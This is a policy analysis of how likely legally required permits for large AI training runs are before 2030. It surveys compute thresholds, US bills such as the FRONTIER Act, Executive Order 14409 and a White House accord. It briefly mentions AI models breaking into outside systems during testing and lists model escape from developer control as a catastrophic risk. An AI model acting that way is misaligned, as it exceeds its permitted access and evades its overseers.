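# How Likely Are Permits for Large AI Training Runs, and Do AI Timeline Forecasts Allow for Them?

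## What a training permit is and what would count as enacting one

A training permit is a legal requirement that a developer get a public authority's approval before starting a large AI training run. In the United States, a company similarly needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a nuclear plant. Since 2023, senators, researchers and the head of at least one AI company have proposed something similar for AI. Requiring approval this early lets the authority act before anyone can steal, leak or misuse the model, but it must decide without being able to examine the model.

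A permit law might also delay the arrival of very capable AI by making developers wait for approval. Many forecasts of when such AI will arrive depend on how fast developers scale up their training runs. How much a permit law should change these forecasts depends on how likely the law is and whether the forecasters have already accounted for it.

### Training runs and the 10^26 line

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters until the model does its task well. The training run is this whole computation, from pretraining (the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text) through the later stages that refine its skills and behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the run performs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing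 this total with the speed of a chip. For example, one Nvidia A100 processor running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The usual American figure is 10^26. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, supply the inputs for turning that into chips and days. Their reference chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and they assume that pretraining achieves between 15 and 35 percent of the peak. At 35 percent:

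10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 80 million chip-hours

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 33 days to finish the run. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $120 million to $240 million. At 15 percent efficiency, the same run would take 78 days and cost more than twice as much.

Few companies can do this, so a permit system could at least be administered. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure. This matters more for permits than for any other kind of rule, because a permit is decided before training, when nobody can measure the model's capabilities. But Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter that picks out models for the regulator's attention, with tests of the model then determining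 most of what the regulator does. Without a finished model to test, an authority deciding on a permit would have to go by the planned compute, the developer's precautions and the results from earlier models. A permit would therefore depend more on compute, a crude measure, than they recommend.

Training compute has become a cruder measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below 10^26. They also note that a statute would have to say whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because the later stages usually made up only about 1 percent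 of the total. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put that share at 10 to 20 percent. A run could therefore need a permit under one law but not under another with the same threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^26 at two in April 2025. It projected a median of 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148, assuming developers keep adding compute at the same pace as before. If they do, an office staffed for a handful of applications would face dozens.

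The rule would not cover most of a developer's research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, and much of that could continue while a permit application was pending.

### The ladder of rules

People use "licensing AI" to mean several rules that differ a good deal in strength. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, and the main differences are in the last column.

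| Rule | What it does | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | The developer must publish how it handles severe risks | The run goes ahead |
| Notification | The developer must tell the authority about the model | The run goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | The developer must test the model for dangers | The run goes ahead |
| Release veto | The authority can stop the release or use of a finished model | The run goes ahead |
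| Blocking power | The authority can stop a particular run | The run goes ahead |
| Training permit | The developer needs approval before the run begins | The run may not begin |
| Moratorium | Nobody may begin a covered run | The run may not begin, and no approval is on offer |

California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, is an example of the lowest rung. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it requires large developers to publish a framework covering their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their mitigations and the security of their models. A developer that does this and meets the law's other requirements can train any model it wants.

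The EU's AI Act, with its lower threshold of 10^25, is the clearest example of a notification requirement. Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it, but does not have to stop training while it waits for a reply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed a similar duty for planned runs above 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) pointed out that it was unclear what the Department of Commerce could do if it learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

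The AI Act is also an example of mandatory testing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of the largest models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider does the testing, and no official has to approve the results before training continues.

The Federal Aviation Administration has a release veto over airplanes, because it must approve each new type before it flies. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, proposed a similar veto for AI, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's safety reviews, at a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). A release veto applies only after the developer has spent the money on training and the model exists. Thieves can then steal the model, and unless the veto also covers internal use, the company can use it for its own research.

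Clear examples of a blocking power are hard to find. The closest is a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The model would not have to be still in training. With any power of this kind, the government has to notice a danger, decide and act while the computation continues.

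The strongest measure is a moratorium. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), which covers the same Senate hearing, mentions a 2023 call for a six-month pause on more powerful models. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a stronger version from September 2026, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence.

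The permit is the only rule on the ladder that makes approval a condition of starting a run. The five weaker rules let a run begin without approval, and under a moratorium there is no approval to apply for. A slow or understaffed agency helps the developer when it only has the power to block runs, but holds the developer up when it must issue permits, even if it never refuses one. Under the same statute, an agency that approved every application within a week would hardly slow AI, while one that took a year might slow it a great deal.

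### The enactment test

This report is about the probability that, before 1 January 2030, the US federal government, the United Kingdom or the European Union will adopt a binding rule that forbids covered training runs without a public authority's prior approval.

An act of Congress counts as enactment, and so does a federal regulation or order with legal force. State laws do not count, however strict. A rule that lets a run begin after a set number of days unless the authority objects is a blocking power with a waiting period, and it does not count because the run can proceed without approval. A licence for the company counts if a covered run is illegal without it. The trigger need not be compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies above a certain level of research spending, and a permit requirement with that trigger would count.

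The test is whether a law is enacted, meaning finally adopted. A law is in force only when its duties bind, which can be much later. The EU adopted the AI Act in spring 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a permit law were adopted in mid-2028 and followed that schedule, it would bind its first training run in late 2029.

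The test excludes de facto licences, which are voluntary in law but which developers cannot in practice refuse. A White House executive order in June 2026 could lead to one. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to share certain models with the federal government before public release. If a company lost its government contracts for declining, the framework would work much like a licence, though for release and not for training. Such pressure can matter more than a weak statute. But the government can drop it without a vote, and outsiders would struggle to agree on the day it became compulsory, so it is a poor event to put a probability on.

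No permit rule exists today in the EU, the US or the UK. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU's threshold duties as in force, the American reporting order as revoked and the British code of practice as non-statutory. None of the three instruments ever required approval to train. Congress was not close to enacting a permit rule in the autumn, judging by Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which described President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

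### How licensing entered politics in 2023

The idea reached Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear plants, which nobody can simply decide to build, and asked whether tools like Altman's should need a licence. Altman said yes. When Senator John Kennedy later asked him for concrete reforms, Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence.

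It is unclear whether Altman was proposing a training permit. An "effort" could be a training run or a product, and his second proposal, a set of tests that a model must pass before deployment, is a release veto. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not the models that existed then. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and supported, at most, "potentially" licensing some tools.

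Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of that subcommittee, published a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The framework, posted on Blumenthal's Senate website, calls for a licensing regime, run by an independent oversight body, for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

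The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* took the framework to mean that companies must apply for and receive a licence when they develop the models it covers. On that reading, it would probably have passed the enactment test. But the licensing paragraph uses both "register" and "license" and doesn't specify when a company needs a licence. A bill based on it could have created either a training permit or something closer to a registry with audits.

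In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek also hedged on this point, recommending a licensing regime for the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. By May 2025 the industry's tone had changed. Altman, testifying again before the Senate, asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*). A permit could be designed to cause no delay, but few people would design one that way.

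### What a timeline forecast states

A timeline forecast gives, for each date, the probability that AI will have reached a stated milestone by then. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster puts the chance at 50 percent. Anderljung and Korinek cite a now-old survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which the median researcher gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. A year earlier, the same survey had put that date at 2060.

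A median forecast leaves a 50 percent chance that the milestone comes later or never, and the median year need not be the most likely one. Two forecasters with the same median can disagree sharply about the chance of arrival within three years. Forecasts for different milestones, such as AI that automates programming and AI that outperforms people at everything, can be years apart without contradicting each other.

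An unconditional forecast accounts for everything that might happen, including wars, chip shortages and new laws. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met, as in "50 percent by 2031, if no government deliberately slows development". If a permit law took effect in 2029, that forecast would no longer apply, so it could not be counted as wrong. A reader who repeats the date without the condition is in effect setting the chance of a slowdown at zero.

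How far a permit rule moves a forecast date depends on when the rule is in force and how long approvals take. A law adopted in December 2029 would count as enactment, but it wouldn't move any forecast date before 2030 unless developers changed their plans in anticipation.

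## Bills in the US Congress and their chances

Four federal proposals from 2025 and 2026 come close to requiring a permit for training, but none would clearly make a developer wait for approval before starting a run. The strongest, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a run in an emergency. A permit law before 2030 would therefore require a new bill or a heavily amended one. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they won't have the votes to override a veto on their own.

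### The four proposals

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework called for licensing, introduced a milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It covers anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and taking steps to start the training run counts as developing. These developers must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, if the Secretary of Energy asks, hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters). Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting both duties, and the penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day.

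The bill sets no standard that a model has to pass before release. The programme tests the model, partly by having experts attack its safeguards, and gives the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that cooperates can then release the model even if the report is damning. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Blumenthal as arguing that the bill would put a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

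S. 2938 keeps licensing only as something to study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends, among other things, "licensing requirements". Congress would then have to pass a second law to require licenses. If S. 2938 became law in mid-2027, the plan would be due by mid-2028, during a presidential campaign.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. In June 2026, the *S. 2938* page on the bill tracker Legisletter still listed that referral as the latest action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but industry opposition could still stop it.

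In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. A higher tier starts at $500 million in revenue. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26.

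The draft's sections on frontier AI cover transparency, outside audits, whistleblowers and state laws. The draft includes a licence for the auditors, but none of the section titles mentions approval of training runs. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

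### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte is the sponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill is H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin.

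The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
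- For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether its precautions are adequate.

Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If small models keep getting more capable, as with o1-mini, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

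One clause in the bill is close to a permit requirement. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company without one would pay a penalty of $10,000 a day. The clause gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a statement because the planned run is dangerous, so it is a registration requirement and fails the enactment test. But the bill already bars development without a statement, so an amendment changing "filed with the Under Secretary" to "approved by the Under Secretary" would turn the clause into a licence for the company, which would pass the test.

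The emergency authority is a clearer blocking power than the one in the House "kill switch" bill of the same month, because it expressly covers development. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with building a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

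An order would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and bears the burden of showing that the evidence supports the order.
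3. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To keep the suspension going, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time and no limit on the number of renewals.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. While an order is still provisional, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to it. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to 10 years in prison.

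These powers are strong enough to stop a run. A provisional order could last longer than the 33 days that a run of 10^26 operations takes on 100,000 H800 chips. But the Secretary could stop a run only after showing that the danger is already present or impending, and before the run starts, there would be little evidence except the developer's earlier models.

### Senator Warner's bill and the ladder

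Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The bill would cover models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It has no compute threshold. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work out how to test models for these abilities.

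Sen. Mark Warner's plan would require a company to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release, and to enter the model in a public registry. A company that withholds access would have seven days to withdraw the model and comply, after which the fine would be at least $100,000 a day. The text makes the access mandatory but not the testing, although Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described it as mandatory government testing. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that release does not depend on the agency finishing its tests, and that the company may ignore any guidance it receives.

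S. 5061 had no cosponsors by August, according to AIP's bill tracker (*Secure AI Development Act of 2026*). Like S. 2938, it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents*).

| Proposal | Before training | Before release | Who can say no | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Join the testing programme | Be taking part in the programme | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Mandatory testing |
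| Great American AI Act draft (Obernolte, Trahan) | No section on approval | Transparency duties and outside audits | No section on a veto | Published safety plans, with audits |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan, Franklin) | File a disclosure statement | Publish a report on the model | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Blocking power |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | Nothing | Register, and give the NSA 21 days' access | Nobody | Notification, with access to the model |

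Together, the proposals cover four of the five rungs below a permit. The sponsors who have worked longest on the subject have moved away from licensing since 2023, and the House members wrote their proposal so that a run can go ahead unless the government acts to stop it. A permit is therefore less likely than one might infer from the number of AI safety bills in Congress.

### How a bill becomes law, and how often

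A permit bill would have to clear these steps:

1. **Committee.** A member introduces the bill and the chamber refers it to a committee. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills die here.
2. **The House.** Majority leaders choose what reaches the floor. Passage takes a simple majority, or 218 votes if all 435 members vote.
3. **The Senate.** Opponents can keep debate going until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The bill then needs a simple majority.
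4. **One text.** Both chambers must pass identical wording.
5. **The president.** The president can sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote step through a procedure called reconciliation. But Senate rules bar provisions from these bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would almost certainly exclude a permit requirement.

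Members have recently introduced more than 15,000 bills per two-year Congress and enacted roughly 300 laws, or about 2 percent. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The 2 percent figure understates the chances of a serious proposal, though, because many members introduce bills to make a point or introduce near copies of each other's bills. A bill has a better chance if the majority party's leaders push it, because they control the committees and the calendar.

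The count also excludes proposals that become law inside another bill. Two of the AI laws that these proposals would amend passed this way. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 was one division of that year's defence bill. The law behind the NSA's AI Security Center, which would receive models under Warner's bill, was part of the defence package for 2025. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so a provision in the final text is very likely to become law.

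President Trump vetoed the defence bill in the 2020 example over unrelated matters, and Congress overrode him, the only override of his first term. But party leaders and the defence committees negotiate the final text, and they tend to drop anything that could weaken the bill's broad support. A permit for AI training would be far more contentious than a research initiative. Even 2 percent may be too high for a permit, since that is the average for existing bills and there is no permit bill.

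### What preemption does to the odds

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. It is the main attraction of a federal law for AI companies, because it would replace a growing set of state rules with a single standard. This gives the companies, and Republicans sympathetic to them, a reason to accept some federal duties.

Overriding state AI laws has also made a federal law hard to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The moratorium offered almost nothing in return for the states' powers. The June 2026 draft offered audits and transparency in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, but unions and consumer advocates still opposed it.

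The FRONTIER Act would block a narrower set of state laws, but with no time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. It is unclear how the word "new" affects existing laws, such as California's SB 53. But the clause on audits mentions requirements to obtain "approval" as a condition of training, so a state permit requirement aimed at catastrophic risk would very probably be void.

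A deal of this kind would probably not make a federal permit more likely before 2030. Companies would be trading state transparency laws for a federal one, and a permit would burden them much more than the state laws do. After passing a compromise, congressional leaders would have less reason to reopen the subject within two years. If the three-year freeze became law in 2027, it would expire in 2030, too late to force a new negotiation within the period considered here.

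The FRONTIER Act would also make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict or put conditions on a developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The president could not lawfully require permits on that ground unless Congress passed another law that expressly referred to this section of the Act. Permits on other grounds, such as export control, might still be lawful.

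The Framework (2026), an AI policy podcast, noted in July that safety mandates had bipartisan sponsors in both chambers and were moving faster than the fight over preempting state laws. If Congress can separate the two issues, it could pass safety duties without settling what happens to state laws. But a bill can have bipartisan sponsors and still lack the votes to pass, and the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of these bills, still ties safety duties to preemption.

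### 2027 and 2028: a Democratic Congress and Trump's veto

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which changed who sets the agenda. Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026) reported that they had won at least 259 House seats by 2 December, with three races undecided. They won 215 in 2024. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) called the House result their best in a general election in decades. They also gained nine Senate seats, which gives them 56 votes, counting two independents who caucus with them.

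If every Democrat supported a permit bill, it would pass the House without Republican votes, but it would need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Getting those four is difficult but conceivable, given that Hawley and Blackburn are both sponsors of S. 2938.

The veto is a much bigger obstacle. Trump can still veto any federal legislation, as Revell (2026) pointed out the day after the election in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. An override would need votes from 28 to 31 House Republicans, depending on the last three races, and 11 Republican senators. That is about one in six of the party's House members and one in four of its senators, and a few Democratic defections would raise the numbers. These Republicans would be voting against their own president to impose a rule that none of the four current proposals contains.

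Democrats have also been clearer about wanting to address AI than about how they would regulate it. CGTN's *Midterm power shift sets up new policy battles in US Congress* (2026) listed AI regulation with spending and tariffs among the likely fights as Democrats began to set out their priorities. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expected tougher congressional oversight of technology companies, since Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas. Warner's package is the most concrete Democratic plan of the four discussed here, but its AI bill falls well short of requiring developers to get approval. King & Spalding thought that the package was unlikely to pass in its current form this session, but that its subjects might carry over into 2027.

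The new majorities have other means of pressure. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) mentions investigations, spending negotiations and the power to block nominees. Democrats could attach AI provisions to a spending or defence bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. But they will have many demands in those negotiations, and a training permit would have to take priority over most of them.

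A weaker law is much more plausible. Trump has opposed regulation, but a version of the FRONTIER Act would give Republicans preemption of state laws and Democrats audits, and it already has sponsors from both parties. A chance of about 1 percent seems reasonable for a permit requirement in these two years, leaving aside the possible effect of a major AI incident.

### 2029: a new president, but only one year

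Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and his successor will take office with a newly elected Congress. If the new president supported permits, a bill would no longer need two-thirds majorities to override a veto, and the main obstacle would be getting 60 votes in the Senate. A Senate majority could remove the 60-vote requirement by changing the chamber's rules, but both parties have so far refused to do this for ordinary legislation.

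Congress would then have less than a year after the inauguration to enact a permit law, because the enactment test closes on 1 January 2030. President Obama took office in January 2009 with congressional majorities about as large as those Democrats will have in 2027, and he signed his health care law after 14 months and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms after 18. A permit law that moved at either pace would miss the deadline. To pass in time, it would probably need a text that committees had already worked through in 2027 and 2028, even if Trump had vetoed that text or the Senate had blocked it. The Democratic majorities of 2027 could make a permit more likely mainly by holding hearings, settling the definitions and building a coalition before a president who would sign the law takes office.

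A rough calculation for 2029 multiplies three judgments. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the election produces a president and majorities open to a strict AI law. Suppose that, if it does, there is a 20 percent chance that their leaders choose a permit over testing, audits or an emergency power. And suppose such a bill has a 30 percent chance of becoming law within the year:

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.03

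This gives about 3 percent for 2029, and about 4 percent for Congress over the whole period. The second judgment is the weakest. It should be low based on the four proposals, but all of them predate the new Congress. If a committee chair introduced a bill in 2027 with a real approval requirement, it would be reasonable to double that judgment to 40 percent, which would raise the estimate for 2029 to 6 percent.

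## Action by the President and by US states

A president can restrict AI companies without a new law from Congress, by signing an order or having an agency write a regulation under an existing statute. Either could pass the enactment test. President Trump has refused to create such a restriction, although his administration has intervened over finished models. The chance of a permit by executive action before 2030 is perhaps 2 percent. States can also act without Congress, and California could probably adopt a permit rule sooner than the federal government, but a state permit would not count.

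### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, mentions reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders.

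The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, which works like this:

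1. While a model is still in development, the developer can ask the government whether it is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

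The order does not let the government delay or forbid a model's release after examining it. It has no compute threshold and does not specify whether "access" includes the model's weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short. The framework is weaker than a notification requirement because developers do not have to tell the government anything.

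The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. No federal document rejects training permits more directly. But the disclaimer only limits what officials can do under that section of the order, and Trump or a successor could sign a different order at any time.

It is hard to know how the framework works in practice because the White House has kept it secret. The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation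 framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers.

### Whether the framework is a licence in practice

The strongest case that the government already licenses AI comes from a liberal think tank, in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It rests on what happened in the weeks after Trump signed the order:

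- On 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access.
- On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request.
- On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

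The Center concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's models will treat a request as an order. The government then decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

This is a good argument for finished models. OpenAI waited 12 days before a broad launch, which is close to a release veto. But the evidence comes from two companies in one summer, and only Anthropic was legally compelled. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, such as keeping government contracts or avoiding blame for a cyberattack.

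The argument doesn't extend to training. OpenAI and Anthropic had already built all three models when the government intervened, and the Center describes no case of a developer asking permission to start a training run. The Center is therefore describing a de facto veto over releases, which would not count as enactment.

The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims licensing. That describes the order correctly but doesn't explain the export controls, which Commerce imposed ten days later under a separate power. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review, which would still be weaker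 than a permit requirement.

The events of June still matter for the odds, because they show that an administration opposed to regulation will restrict a model within weeks if it considers the model dangerous enough. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations", and another firm, King & Spalding, thought the executive branch might later impose some form of review before launch. Both were writing about release, and a stronger release review might even reduce the demand for training permits, because officials could say that they already check the most dangerous models.

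### The White House Accord

Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The White House has since listed xAI as SpaceX.

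Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it accesses other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
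- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and oversees the repairs

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

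A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty under the Accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could sue a company for deceiving the public about its safety practices. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the Commission. The more realistic sanction is losing the administration's favour, which can harm a company, as Anthropic's experience in June shows.

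Unlike Executive Order 14409, the Accord covers training. But each company does its own monitoring, and an auditor who finds a fault can only report it to the company. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. If Congress did so word for word, the result would be a law on audits and board oversight, similar to parts of the FRONTIER Act and much weaker than a permit requirement.

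### Why the administration refuses a slowdown

By the time of the Accord, several of its signatories had backed slower AI development. Trump and Sacks, who still advises him on AI, rejected the idea in September for different reasons.

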